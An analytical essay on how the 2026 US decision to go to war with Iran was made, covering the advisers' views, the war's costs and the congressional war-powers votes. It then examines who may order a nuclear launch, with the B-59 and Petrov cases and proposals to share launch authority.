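Most of what outsiders know about the deliberations comes from Jonathan Swan and Maggie Haberman of the New York Times, whose account also appeared in The Irish Times as *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns*. They interviewed people who insisted on anonymity, and the White House declined to comment. The account can't be checked against a public recording, as accounts of Kennedy's meetings in 1962 can. Swan and Haberman wrote after the war had disrupted the world's oil supply, so their sources knew which warnings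 had come true, and advisers who had said little in February had good reason to remember having doubts.

### One man in two jobs

In May 2025 Trump replaced his national security adviser, Mike Waltz, with Marco Rubio, who remained secretary of state. Only Henry Kissinger had previously held both jobs at once. That month the White House also dismissed or reassigned much of the National Security Council's staff.

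The national security adviser normally brings the departments' views together and makes sure the president hears the objections to each. A secretary of state represents his own department, so Rubio, who held both jobs, had to manage disputes in which his own department took part. A smaller staff also has fewer people to work out in advance what the United States would do if Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which much of the Gulf's oil and gas is shipped.

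These changes probably harmed preparation more than warning. Trump's senior advisers told him about the main dangers in person, which did not require a large staff.

### Netanyahu's case and the CIA's answer

On 11 February the Israeli prime minister, Binyamin Netanyahu, briefed Trump in the White House Situation Room, with the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service on a screen. The Israelis said that bombing could destroy Iran's ballistic missile programme in a few weeks, that the weakened regime could not close the Strait of Hormuz, and that it would probably do little harm to American interests nearby. They also expected street protests to resume and, with Israeli help, to bring down the government. When the Americans asked about risks, Netanyahu answered that waiting was riskier, because Iran would use the time to build more missiles. Trump told him, "Sounds good to me." Netanyahu's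 argument against waiting resembled the reasoning of Japan's leaders in 1941 and Saddam Hussein in 1990.

Rubio attended, as did the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The vice-president, JD Vance, was in Azerbaijan and could not get back in time. Other cabinet secretaries did not know the meeting was taking place.

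American analysts split the Israeli plan into four aims overnight. On 12 February they told Trump's team that killing Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and crippling the country's ability to threaten its neighbours were achievable, but that starting an uprising and installing a secular government were unrealistic. Ratcliffe called the scenarios for regime change "farcical", and Rubio agreed in cruder language. Caine told the president that the Israelis habitually oversold their plans. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, by contrast, officials had tended to accept intelligence that fitted their policy.

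The assessment changed Trump's aims for the war, but he still wanted to fight it. He said that regime change would be "their problem" and no longer made his decision depend on it. He stayed interested in the first two aims, which his own analysts had just called feasible.

### What each adviser said

Over the next two weeks Caine warned that a major campaign would drastically reduce American stocks of weapons, including missile interceptors, and that he saw no quick way to replace them. He also said the strait would be extremely hard to secure. Trump expected Iran to give in before that became necessary.

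Caine believed his job was to present options and risks without recommending an option, and this made him easy to misread. By Swan and Haberman's account, he might describe a serious difficulty and then mention that the United States had an almost unlimited supply of cheap guided bombs. He meant these as separate observations, but Trump seemed to think the bombs resolved the difficulty.

Vance did the most to prevent the war. He told Trump in front of colleagues that it could cause regional chaos and heavy casualties and break up Trump's political coalition. He also worried that Iran held the advantage in the strait. He preferred no attack, but he expected Trump to act anyway, so he argued for a limited strike. Once a large campaign seemed certain, he argued for overwhelming force, hoping to end it quickly.

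In the last week of February, Trump's envoys reported from Geneva that a nuclear agreement with Iran would take months to negotiate. On 26 February, Trump met his advisers for about an hour and a half and asked each for their view.

| Adviser | Position on 26 February |
|---|---|
| JD Vance, vice-president | A bad idea, but he would support the president |
| Susie Wiles, chief of staff | Go ahead if national security required it |
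| John Ratcliffe, CIA director | No recommendation; killing Khamenei was probably feasible |
| David Warrington, White House counsel | Legal; when pressed, said the United States should join in if Israel was going to attack anyway |
| Steven Cheung, communications director | Hard to explain to voters, but whatever Trump decided would be right |
| Karoline Leavitt, press secretary | The decision was Trump's |
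| Pete Hegseth, defence secretary | In favour, since the United States would have to deal with Iran eventually |
| Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs | No recommendation; set out the risks and the drain on munitions |
| Marco Rubio, secretary of state and national security adviser | Against a war for regime change; destroying the missile programme was achievable |

The planners had kept the group small. It included two people who dealt with the press but not Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard or the two officials who would have to manage an oil crisis, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Energy Secretary Chris Wright.

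Trump ended the discussion by saying, "I think we need to do it." The next afternoon he sent the order from Air Force One, 22 minutes before the deadline Caine had given him. New intelligence that Khamenei would be meeting senior officials above ground had settled the timing. But several advisers said Trump had in effect made up his mind weeks earlier. If they are right, the meeting of 26 February came too late to influence him, as Carter's advice to Deng did in 1979.

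### Nine months of war

The first strikes killed Khamenei and other senior officials. Iran fired missiles and drones at American bases and at Israel. According to *Timeline* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, an Iranian naval commander announced on 3 March that his forces controlled the strait, and five days later the clerics who choose the supreme leader picked Khamenei's son Mojtaba.

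The two governments agreed a ceasefire on 7 April and signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 June. It soon broke down. In July, the United States carried out two rounds of strikes after Iranian attacks on commercial ships, according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026), and Trump suggested that the talks might be over. Associated Press' *Tehran threatens to halt all Mideast energy exports* (2026) reported that the US military had reimposed its blockade of Iranian ports by mid-July.

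On 4 December Iran's top security official said its seven conditions for reopening the strait were not negotiable. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that day that more tankers had come under attack and that American forces had destroyed a second mine-laying drone within a week. The strait was still partly open, but ships that had once sailed through on their own now needed an escort. The US military said it had guided more than 4,000 commercial vessels out through the strait in recent months.

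The Pentagon's estimate of its spending on the war rose from $33.4 billion at the end of June to $37.5 billion in July. By late October it was over $47 billion, including more than $29 billion to replace munitions, according to Geo News' *US costs of Iran war rise to over $47 billion* (2026). It is unclear whether these sums include repairs to bases. The Department of Defense Inspector General's report to Congress, *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), counts 14 American service members dead and 417 wounded by 30 June. Four more died in July. The administration lists those four in a separate category, according to the law professor Jack Goldsmith's *Inspectors General Live!* (2026). The Congressional Research Service has counted 81 American aircraft lost or damaged, according to Scanlon's *US aircraft lost or damaged in Iran war nearly doubles* (2026). These figures exclude Iranian, Israeli and Gulf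 state losses.

### Forecasts and results

| Question | Israeli briefing | American advisers | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could Iran block the strait? | It would be too weak | Caine and Vance saw a serious risk | Iran claimed control within days and ships were still under attack |
| Would the war drain munitions? | Waiting would make action costlier | Caine expected drastic depletion | "Strategic inventory shortfalls", in the inspector general's words |
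| Would Iran hit American interests nearby? | Probably very little | Vance thought nobody could predict its retaliation | Iranian strikes damaged or destroyed hundreds of structures at bases in eight countries |
| Would the regime fall? | Bombing and protests could topple it | "Farcical" | Khamenei's son succeeded him |
| Could force cripple Iran's missiles? | Yes, in a few weeks | The analysts and Rubio thought it achievable | Iran recovered buried missiles and drones during the ceasefire |

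The administration disputes the inspector general's finding on munitions. Experts expect contractors to need about three years to restore stocks of advanced missiles and interceptors, according to the Associated Press' *US watchdog tallies Iran war's hit to weapons stockpiles, military bases* (2026), but the Pentagon says it has all the weapons it needs and Trump says production has never been higher. The finding deserves more weight than these denials. Trump nominated the inspector general, who cited the Pentagon's own acquisition office and, as Goldsmith points out, published the finding because the law required a report.

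The American advisers were also too hopeful on the last question. Trump had based his decision on two aims, killing Khamenei and breaking Iran's power to threaten its neighbours, and his analysts had told him he could achieve both. Iran was still threatening ships and bases months later. A more careful assessment of how quickly Iran could dig out its weapons might have influenced him more than another warning about the strait, because it concerned one of his aims. In fairness to the analysts, the ceasefire gave Iran time to recover that a continuous campaign might have denied it.

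### Two judgements

The administration defends the attack first by citing the damage to Iran. Khamenei and many of his senior officials are dead, and American and Israeli forces have struck missile, naval and nuclear sites, including the enrichment plant at Natanz. Trump says the blockade is choking Iran's economy and that he therefore needs neither more bombing nor a deal. Oil prices were slowly falling by late November, according to CBS News' *Iran War Updates*. A supporter could add that Netanyahu may have been right to oppose delay, and that a war in 2028 against a better-armed Iran would have been worse.

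The war is hard to judge against its aims, partly because the full mission statement is secret and partly because the responsible command says it kept adjusting the mission after the war began. The effect on Iran's nuclear programme is also uncertain, because bombing can set a programme back by years, but a government that has lost its leader to an air strike has a stronger motive to build a weapon.

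Critics say the decision process failed. A foreign leader with his own interest in the war put his case to the president before American agencies had examined it. The planners then excluded the officials who knew most about oil to keep the plans secret, and the president's top military adviser never said whether he thought the war was wise. By June, only one American in four thought the war had been worth its costs, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll. But the poll measures the war's popularity rather than the quality of the decision, and outcome bias probably affects the result.

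The war was at least a miscalculation, because Trump predicted a short conflict and it is now in its tenth month. Well-placed people had also given good reasons to reject it beforehand. Whether it was a catastrophic military error depends on how the war ends and how much the damage to Iran turns out to be worth.

### Why the doubts did not stop the war

By these accounts, people whose job was to know the risks warned Trump about the strait and the munitions well before he gave the order. So delivering the same information more efficiently would not have stopped him.

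The deference of Trump's advisers is part of the explanation. Vance promised his support even as he objected. Wiles worried about another Middle Eastern war but did not think it was her place to say so in front of others when the subject was military. The advisers regarded the choice as the president's. Several had voiced their doubts, so this was not groupthink as Janis described it. Trump could also dismiss almost any of them, and a year earlier he had dismissed Caine's predecessor. Vance, an elected official whom Trump could not remove, was the only one who called the war a bad idea, though with nine advisers that may be a coincidence.

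Trump would have been less likely to misunderstand a plain "no" from Caine than a list of risks, but he had already heard a plain "no" from Vance.

Trump's confidence better explains his own choice. Iran had responded weakly when he bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and in January 2026 American commandos had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, without losing anyone. When the commentator Tucker Carlson asked how he knew that a war with Iran would be all right, Trump said, "Because it always is." His advisers doubted the plan, but they had learned to trust his luck after watching the same successes.

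A short run of successes is weak evidence, however. If each such operation had a 30% chance of going badly, three in a row would succeed about 34% of the time (0.7³). The earlier operations were also poor guides to this one. In June 2025 Iran's rulers could limit their response because they expected to survive, but the February 2026 attack began by killing their leader.

The effect of giving advisers a veto would have depended on their willingness to defy the president. Vance, Caine, Rubio and Wiles all seem to have had doubts about the attack. If any of them could have blocked it, and each had an independent 20% chance of doing so, there was a 59% chance that at least one would have. If they were as deferential as they appeared on 26 February, and each had only a 5% chance, the combined chance was 19%. In 1941, Japan's navy minister had the power to obstruct a war he doubted but did not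 use it.

Blocking the American attack might not have kept the peace. Warrington assumed that Israel might go ahead alone, in which case Iran could have fired at American bases anyway. And a committee that required unanimity might have settled on the limited strike Vance had once argued for, which could have grown into the same war.

Even so, the most direct explanation of why the doubts did not stop the war is that no adviser could veto it. Trump's confidence explains why he wanted the war, and deference explains why his advisers opposed it only mildly, but even bolder advisers could only have tried to persuade him.

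### Congress votes afterwards

The constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and the obvious way to veto the attack would have been a vote beforehand, but Congress did not hold one. Members who opposed the war then tried repeatedly to end it under the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law meant to limit a president's use of force without Congress's consent. One attempt failed in the Senate by 47 votes to 48 on 16 June, according to *Senate Fails To Advance Iran War Powers Resolution* (DeCamp, 2026), an article on a website that opposes the war.

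A week later the Senate voted 50 to 48 for a resolution directing Trump to halt military action, which the House had already passed. *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026) reported that it was the first time since 1973 that both chambers had told a president to withdraw forces from hostilities. The White House replied that the resolution had no legal force, that it had passed only because two Republicans were absent, and that the April ceasefire had already ended the hostilities. The legal position is unsettled because the 1973 law does not require the president's signature on such a resolution, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that a measure of this kind must go to him to have effect.

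If that ruling applies, Trump could veto the resolution, and Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. That means 67 votes in a full Senate, 17 more than the war's opponents had. Because the law did not clearly require Congress's consent before the attack, Trump could start the war without a majority, and his opponents then needed a supermajority to stop it.

Trump might well have won a vote in Congress in February. His party controlled both chambers, and Zengerle notes that until recently he had near-unanimous support from its members. A public debate would still have required him to explain how he would keep the Strait of Hormuz open, but it would also have removed any chance of surprising Khamenei.

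In late July the House passed a second resolution and the Senate rejected a similar one, according to Associated Press' *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026). On 24 September the Senate rejected another by 49 to 50, with one Democrat absent. DeCamp's *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution* (2026) points out that if she had voted for it, Vice-President Vance could have broken the tie. Vance had advised against the war, but DeCamp expected that he could use his vote to keep it going.

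## Who may order a nuclear launch

Trump did not need anyone's consent to attack Iran with conventional weapons, and he would not need it to use nuclear weapons. One mistaken order to launch nuclear missiles could kill more people than all the errors described so far, and no one can recall the missiles after launch.

### Presidents, prime ministers and councils

| State | Who may order a launch | Must anyone else agree? |
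|---|---|---|
| United States | The president | No |
| Russia | The president | Unknown |
| Britain | The prime minister | No other minister |
| India | A council chaired by the prime minister | Officially yes, but its voting rules are secret |
| Pakistan | A council chaired by the prime minister | Officially yes, but the army dominates it |

In the United States, the president's sole authority began as a restraint on the army. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, recounts that the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff approved the order to bomb Japan in July 1945, and that President Harry Truman mostly let a plan he had inherited go ahead. After Nagasaki he told the army to drop no more atomic bombs without his permission. In 1948 the National Security Council adopted the rule that the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. No general can use one without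 the president's permission, but according to the Congressional Research Service, neither military leaders nor Congress can overrule a president who orders a launch.

Russia's published doctrine also leaves the decision to the president. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff have command briefcases like his, but outsiders don't know whether either man has to take part in a launch or can only advise. Even if one of them must take part, the president can dismiss both.

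New British prime ministers write to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. They make this choice alone but without a deadline. While the government survives, a launch order would pass through the chief of the defence staff, who might refuse one that seemed deranged, though no chief has ever done so.

In 2003 India's government described its Political Council as "the sole body which can authorize the use of nuclear weapons". The government has not said whether the prime minister could act alone if the other members were dead or unreachable. India promises not to use nuclear weapons first. A council suits that policy because a government that plans to respond only after an attack has more time to meet.

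Pakistan's National Command Authority has included the president, several ministers and the heads of all three armed services, according to The Week's *There is now only one power czar in Pakistan* (2025). In November 2025 Pakistan amended its constitution to make the army chief, Asim Munir, chief of defence forces as well. He now outranks the heads of the navy and air force and has full command of the division that manages the nuclear stockpile, according to Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025).

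Pakistan also abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs and gave the chairman's nuclear duties to a new commander, according to South Asian Voices. Under the National Assembly's text, the prime minister can appoint this commander on Munir's recommendation. The Express Tribune reports that the commander must be an army general and that no court can hear a challenge to the appointment.

The Week concludes that the council's powers now belong to Munir alone. The other accounts describe changes in who runs the nuclear forces, not in whose consent a launch requires, so they don't support so strong a claim. But the council has probably become less independent, since its air force and navy members now answer to its army member.

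### What the second key checks

An American president who orders a launch proves his identity with a code from a card. The Pentagon's command centre can then send a coded message of about 150 characters within a minute. The two officers in each land-based missile crew compare the codes in the message with codes kept in a safe, and both must turn keys.

These steps show that the order is authentic. They can stop a forger or a single rogue officer, but the crew doesn't learn from them why the president gave the order or whether anyone has attacked the United States. The political scientist Peter Feaver told a Senate committee in 2017 that officers presume an order is legal if it comes through the chain of command.

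A single missile crew can't block a launch by refusing, either. Five crews control each squadron of 50 missiles, and any two can launch them, so the squadron can fire even if an attack has killed some of its crews. If each crew had an independent 50% chance of refusing, the missiles would still launch 81% of the time.

Only senior officers at the command centre and at Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, would know enough to question an order's wisdom or legality. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that an officer who received an unexplained order should ask for more information, and must refuse if the order is illegal. The Congressional Research Service considers consultation and a revised order more likely than a refusal. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, the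 secretary of defence does not have to confirm the order, though many people believe otherwise.

Officials have sometimes tried to add an informal check. In 1974 Defence Secretary James Schlesinger, worried by Richard Nixon's behaviour, told officers to consult him or the secretary of state if Nixon ordered a launch. General Mark Milley made a similar request of officers in January 2021. But the officers had no duty to follow these instructions if the president gave a lawful order.

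Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, doubts that a president could start a nuclear war on a whim. He worries more about erratic behaviour during a war, when a president can more easily argue that a strike is legal. For example, a president could argue that an attack killing 7 million Russians was proportionate if it would save 170 million Americans, though he would have to show the lawyers that it would save them.

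### Three officers on the B-59

On 27 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small practice charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Their crews didn't know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine was out of contact with Moscow, its batteries were almost flat, and men were fainting from the heat.

Vadim Orlov, who led the radio interception team on board, gave the best-known account about forty years later. He said the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready. After talking to the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and to Vasili Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, Savitsky calmed down and decided to surface.

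In most retellings, all three officers had to agree to fire, and Arkhipov refused. A captain would normally have needed only the political officer's consent, but Arkhipov happened to be aboard this submarine. Standing orders also required permission from Moscow. The captains later gave different accounts of what their admirals had told them before they sailed, including whether they could fire without Moscow's permission if an attack holed the hull.

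The evidence for Arkhipov's veto is weaker than his fame suggests. American records confirm that practice charges were dropped and that the submarine surfaced, but not what the officers said to each other. Orlov described a consultation rather than a vote, and other submarine captains from the same mission doubted that Savitsky had given the order at all. In 1997, Arkhipov himself stressed the danger after the submarine surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired close to it. He said that a captain could have taken this for an attack and dived. Arkhipov plausibly helped to calm Savitsky, but it is less certain that he used a formal right to stop him.

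### One officer at a warning post

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command post that received warnings from satellites. The computers reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would use far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars had detected nothing. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warnings.

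Petrov could not order a launch, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation even if he had reported an attack. But Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very bad. Because he did not report the alarm as real, Soviet leaders did not have to decide whether to launch, a decision they might have had only minutes to make.

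The cases of Arkhipov and Petrov don't show how often groups or individuals err, though supporters of shared control cite the first and supporters of individual judgement could cite the second. To calculate an error rate, researchers would need to know how many officers faced similar alarms and what they did, and nobody has that record. Someone guessing would also have an even chance of making one correct judgement, and Petrov later put the odds that the attack was real at about fifty-fifty.

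Petrov and Arkhipov did not act in comparable settings either. Petrov was one of several people who could have caught a mistake, and Savitsky might have calmed down without Arkhipov.

### Minutes to decide

A land-based Russian missile could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that time. Analysts estimate that a president would have less than ten minutes to choose a response before the attack began to destroy American missiles and command posts. A six-member council would use more than half of that time if each member spoke for one minute.

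How sure a leader should be before launching depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be. Suppose launching on a false alarm would be 20 times as harmful as letting a real attack destroy the land-based missiles in their silos. The leader should then launch only if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds about 95% (20 divided by 21).

Few alarms would meet that standard. Suppose satellites give a false alarm on one day in 10,000 and never miss a real attack. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, only about 1% of alarms are real. In a crisis, when the daily chance is one in a thousand, about 91% are real. The leader should still wait, but would find it much harder.

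A council might judge a warning of attack no better than a single leader would, because its members would all see the same information. On 9 November 1979 American computers showed a massive Soviet attack after data from a training exercise entered the live warning system. The false attack appeared at several command centres at once, including the Pentagon's. A council meeting then could have voted unanimously to retaliate, just as ministers who share a misleading intelligence estimate tend to be wrong together. Officers dismissed the alarm after checking the satellites and radars directly and finding no missiles.

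An independent sensor can therefore help more than another council member. The American system checks infrared satellites, which detect a launch almost at once, against ground radars, which can pick up a missile about ten minutes later. If the radars independently confirmed only one in a thousand of the satellites' false alarms, an alarm from both on an ordinary day would be real about 91% of the time, compared with 1% for an alarm from the satellites alone. But waiting for the radars uses up ten minutes, and a cyberattack or a shared computer fault could still cause false alarms in both systems.

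William Perry, a former secretary of defence, and the policy analyst Tom Collina propose reducing the pressure to decide quickly by taking land-based missiles off alert and giving up the option of launching them on warning, since submarines at sea would survive to retaliate. Weaver objects that Russia and the United States would race to put their missiles back on alert in a crisis, and whoever finished first might be tempted to strike. He also told Knight-Boyle that the missiles' guidance systems often fail to restart after being switched off.

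Others defend prompt launch because it gives a president more options without ruling out waiting. They add that modern leaders would be unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. But this assumes the president will stay calm, and many critics of sole authority doubt that every president will.

### Proposals to share the authority

The main American proposals concern a president's order to use nuclear weapons before an enemy does. In 2017 the political scientist Richard Betts and the law professor Matthew Waxman proposed, in Lawfare's *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, that two officials certify such an order. The secretary of defence would confirm that it came from the president, and the attorney general would confirm that it was legal. The rule would not apply when the country was under attack.

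Representative Scott Peters's Nuclear First-Strike Security Act would require only the secretary of defence to certify to congressional leaders that a first strike is valid and legal. It makes exceptions for a nuclear attack, a declared war and a launch on warning, according to *Rep. Vasquez Backs Bill to Prevent President from Unilaterally Escalating Iran War* (Office of Rep. Gabe Vasquez, 2026).

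A bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would bar a president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and explicitly authorised their use. They first introduced it in 2016, when Barack Obama was president (Council for Livable World, *Senator Markey and Rep. Lieu Introduce the Restricting First Use*, 2017). Senator William Fulbright had already tried in 1972 to require a declaration of war (Whitlark, 2019).

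None of these proposals would prevent a mistaken launch in response to a false alarm, because they all let the president order a launch when an attack seems to be under way.

### Objections and replies

Opponents argue that getting a second signature would take time. Betts and Waxman respond that their rule would not apply during an attack, when time is shortest. But officials might disagree about whether an attack had begun. *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, a law journal article, defines second use to include a nuclear response to a chemical or biological attack, or to a conventional attack that threatens the state's survival. Under a narrower definition, the same response would be first use and would need approval.

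A harder problem is that requiring approval from Congress or the attorney general could weaken deterrence. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, partly to protect allies from conventional attack. An enemy who expected Congress or the attorney general to refuse might take the threat of first use less seriously. In *Should Presidential Command over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations*, Whitlark rejects both certification and congressional approval. Betts and Waxman say their plan would keep first use available when sensible officials thought it necessary. An enemy would still face some risk of a nuclear response, and even a modest risk may be enough to deter.

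The constitutional objection is that the president commands the armed forces. Knight-Boyle thinks Congress would struggle to limit that power during a war, and that giving unelected officials a veto would be questionable on both constitutional and democratic grounds. Markey argues, in an amendment published by the Office of Sen. Ed Markey (2025), that a nuclear first strike is a major act of war and only Congress can declare war. This argument is strongest in peacetime. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, told Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* that a declaration of war would offer little protection against a president's reckless nuclear decision years into the fighting.

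As for officials' vetoes, officers must already refuse illegal orders, and certification would give that duty clearer legal backing. Betts and Waxman add in *The President and the Bomb* (2018) that the checks would protect the president's command from unauthorised interference.

A president could also replace an official who refused to certify an order. In October 1973, Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, and the next official in line carried out the order the same evening. Similar refusals would delay a first strike by hours, which might be enough time for advisers to change the president's mind, but a determined president would probably find someone to certify the order.

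Congress is harder to replace. Its votes had not stopped the war with Iran by September, according to CBS News' *House votes to limit Trump's power to strike Iran for 3rd time* (2026). But a law requiring advance approval would make opponents' task easier, because the president could not legally strike first if Congress did nothing.

### Where the bills stand

The war with Iran has renewed interest in these bills. In *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, Slovic and McDermott (2026) argue that Trump has many of the psychological traits that could lead a president to use nuclear weapons unwisely. Vasquez announced his support for Peters's bill in April. In late October, more than 200 groups asked Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran, according to Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* (2026).

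Congress has passed none of the proposals. Markey and Lieu reintroduced their bill in January 2025, and the Senate sent its version, the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), to the Foreign Relations Committee. Peters introduced his bill that May. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A weaker House bill, *H.R. 8902* (2022), lapsed in the same way. It would only have required the secretary of defence to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order without a declaration of war. A future Congress could pass a stronger bill, but the president could veto it.
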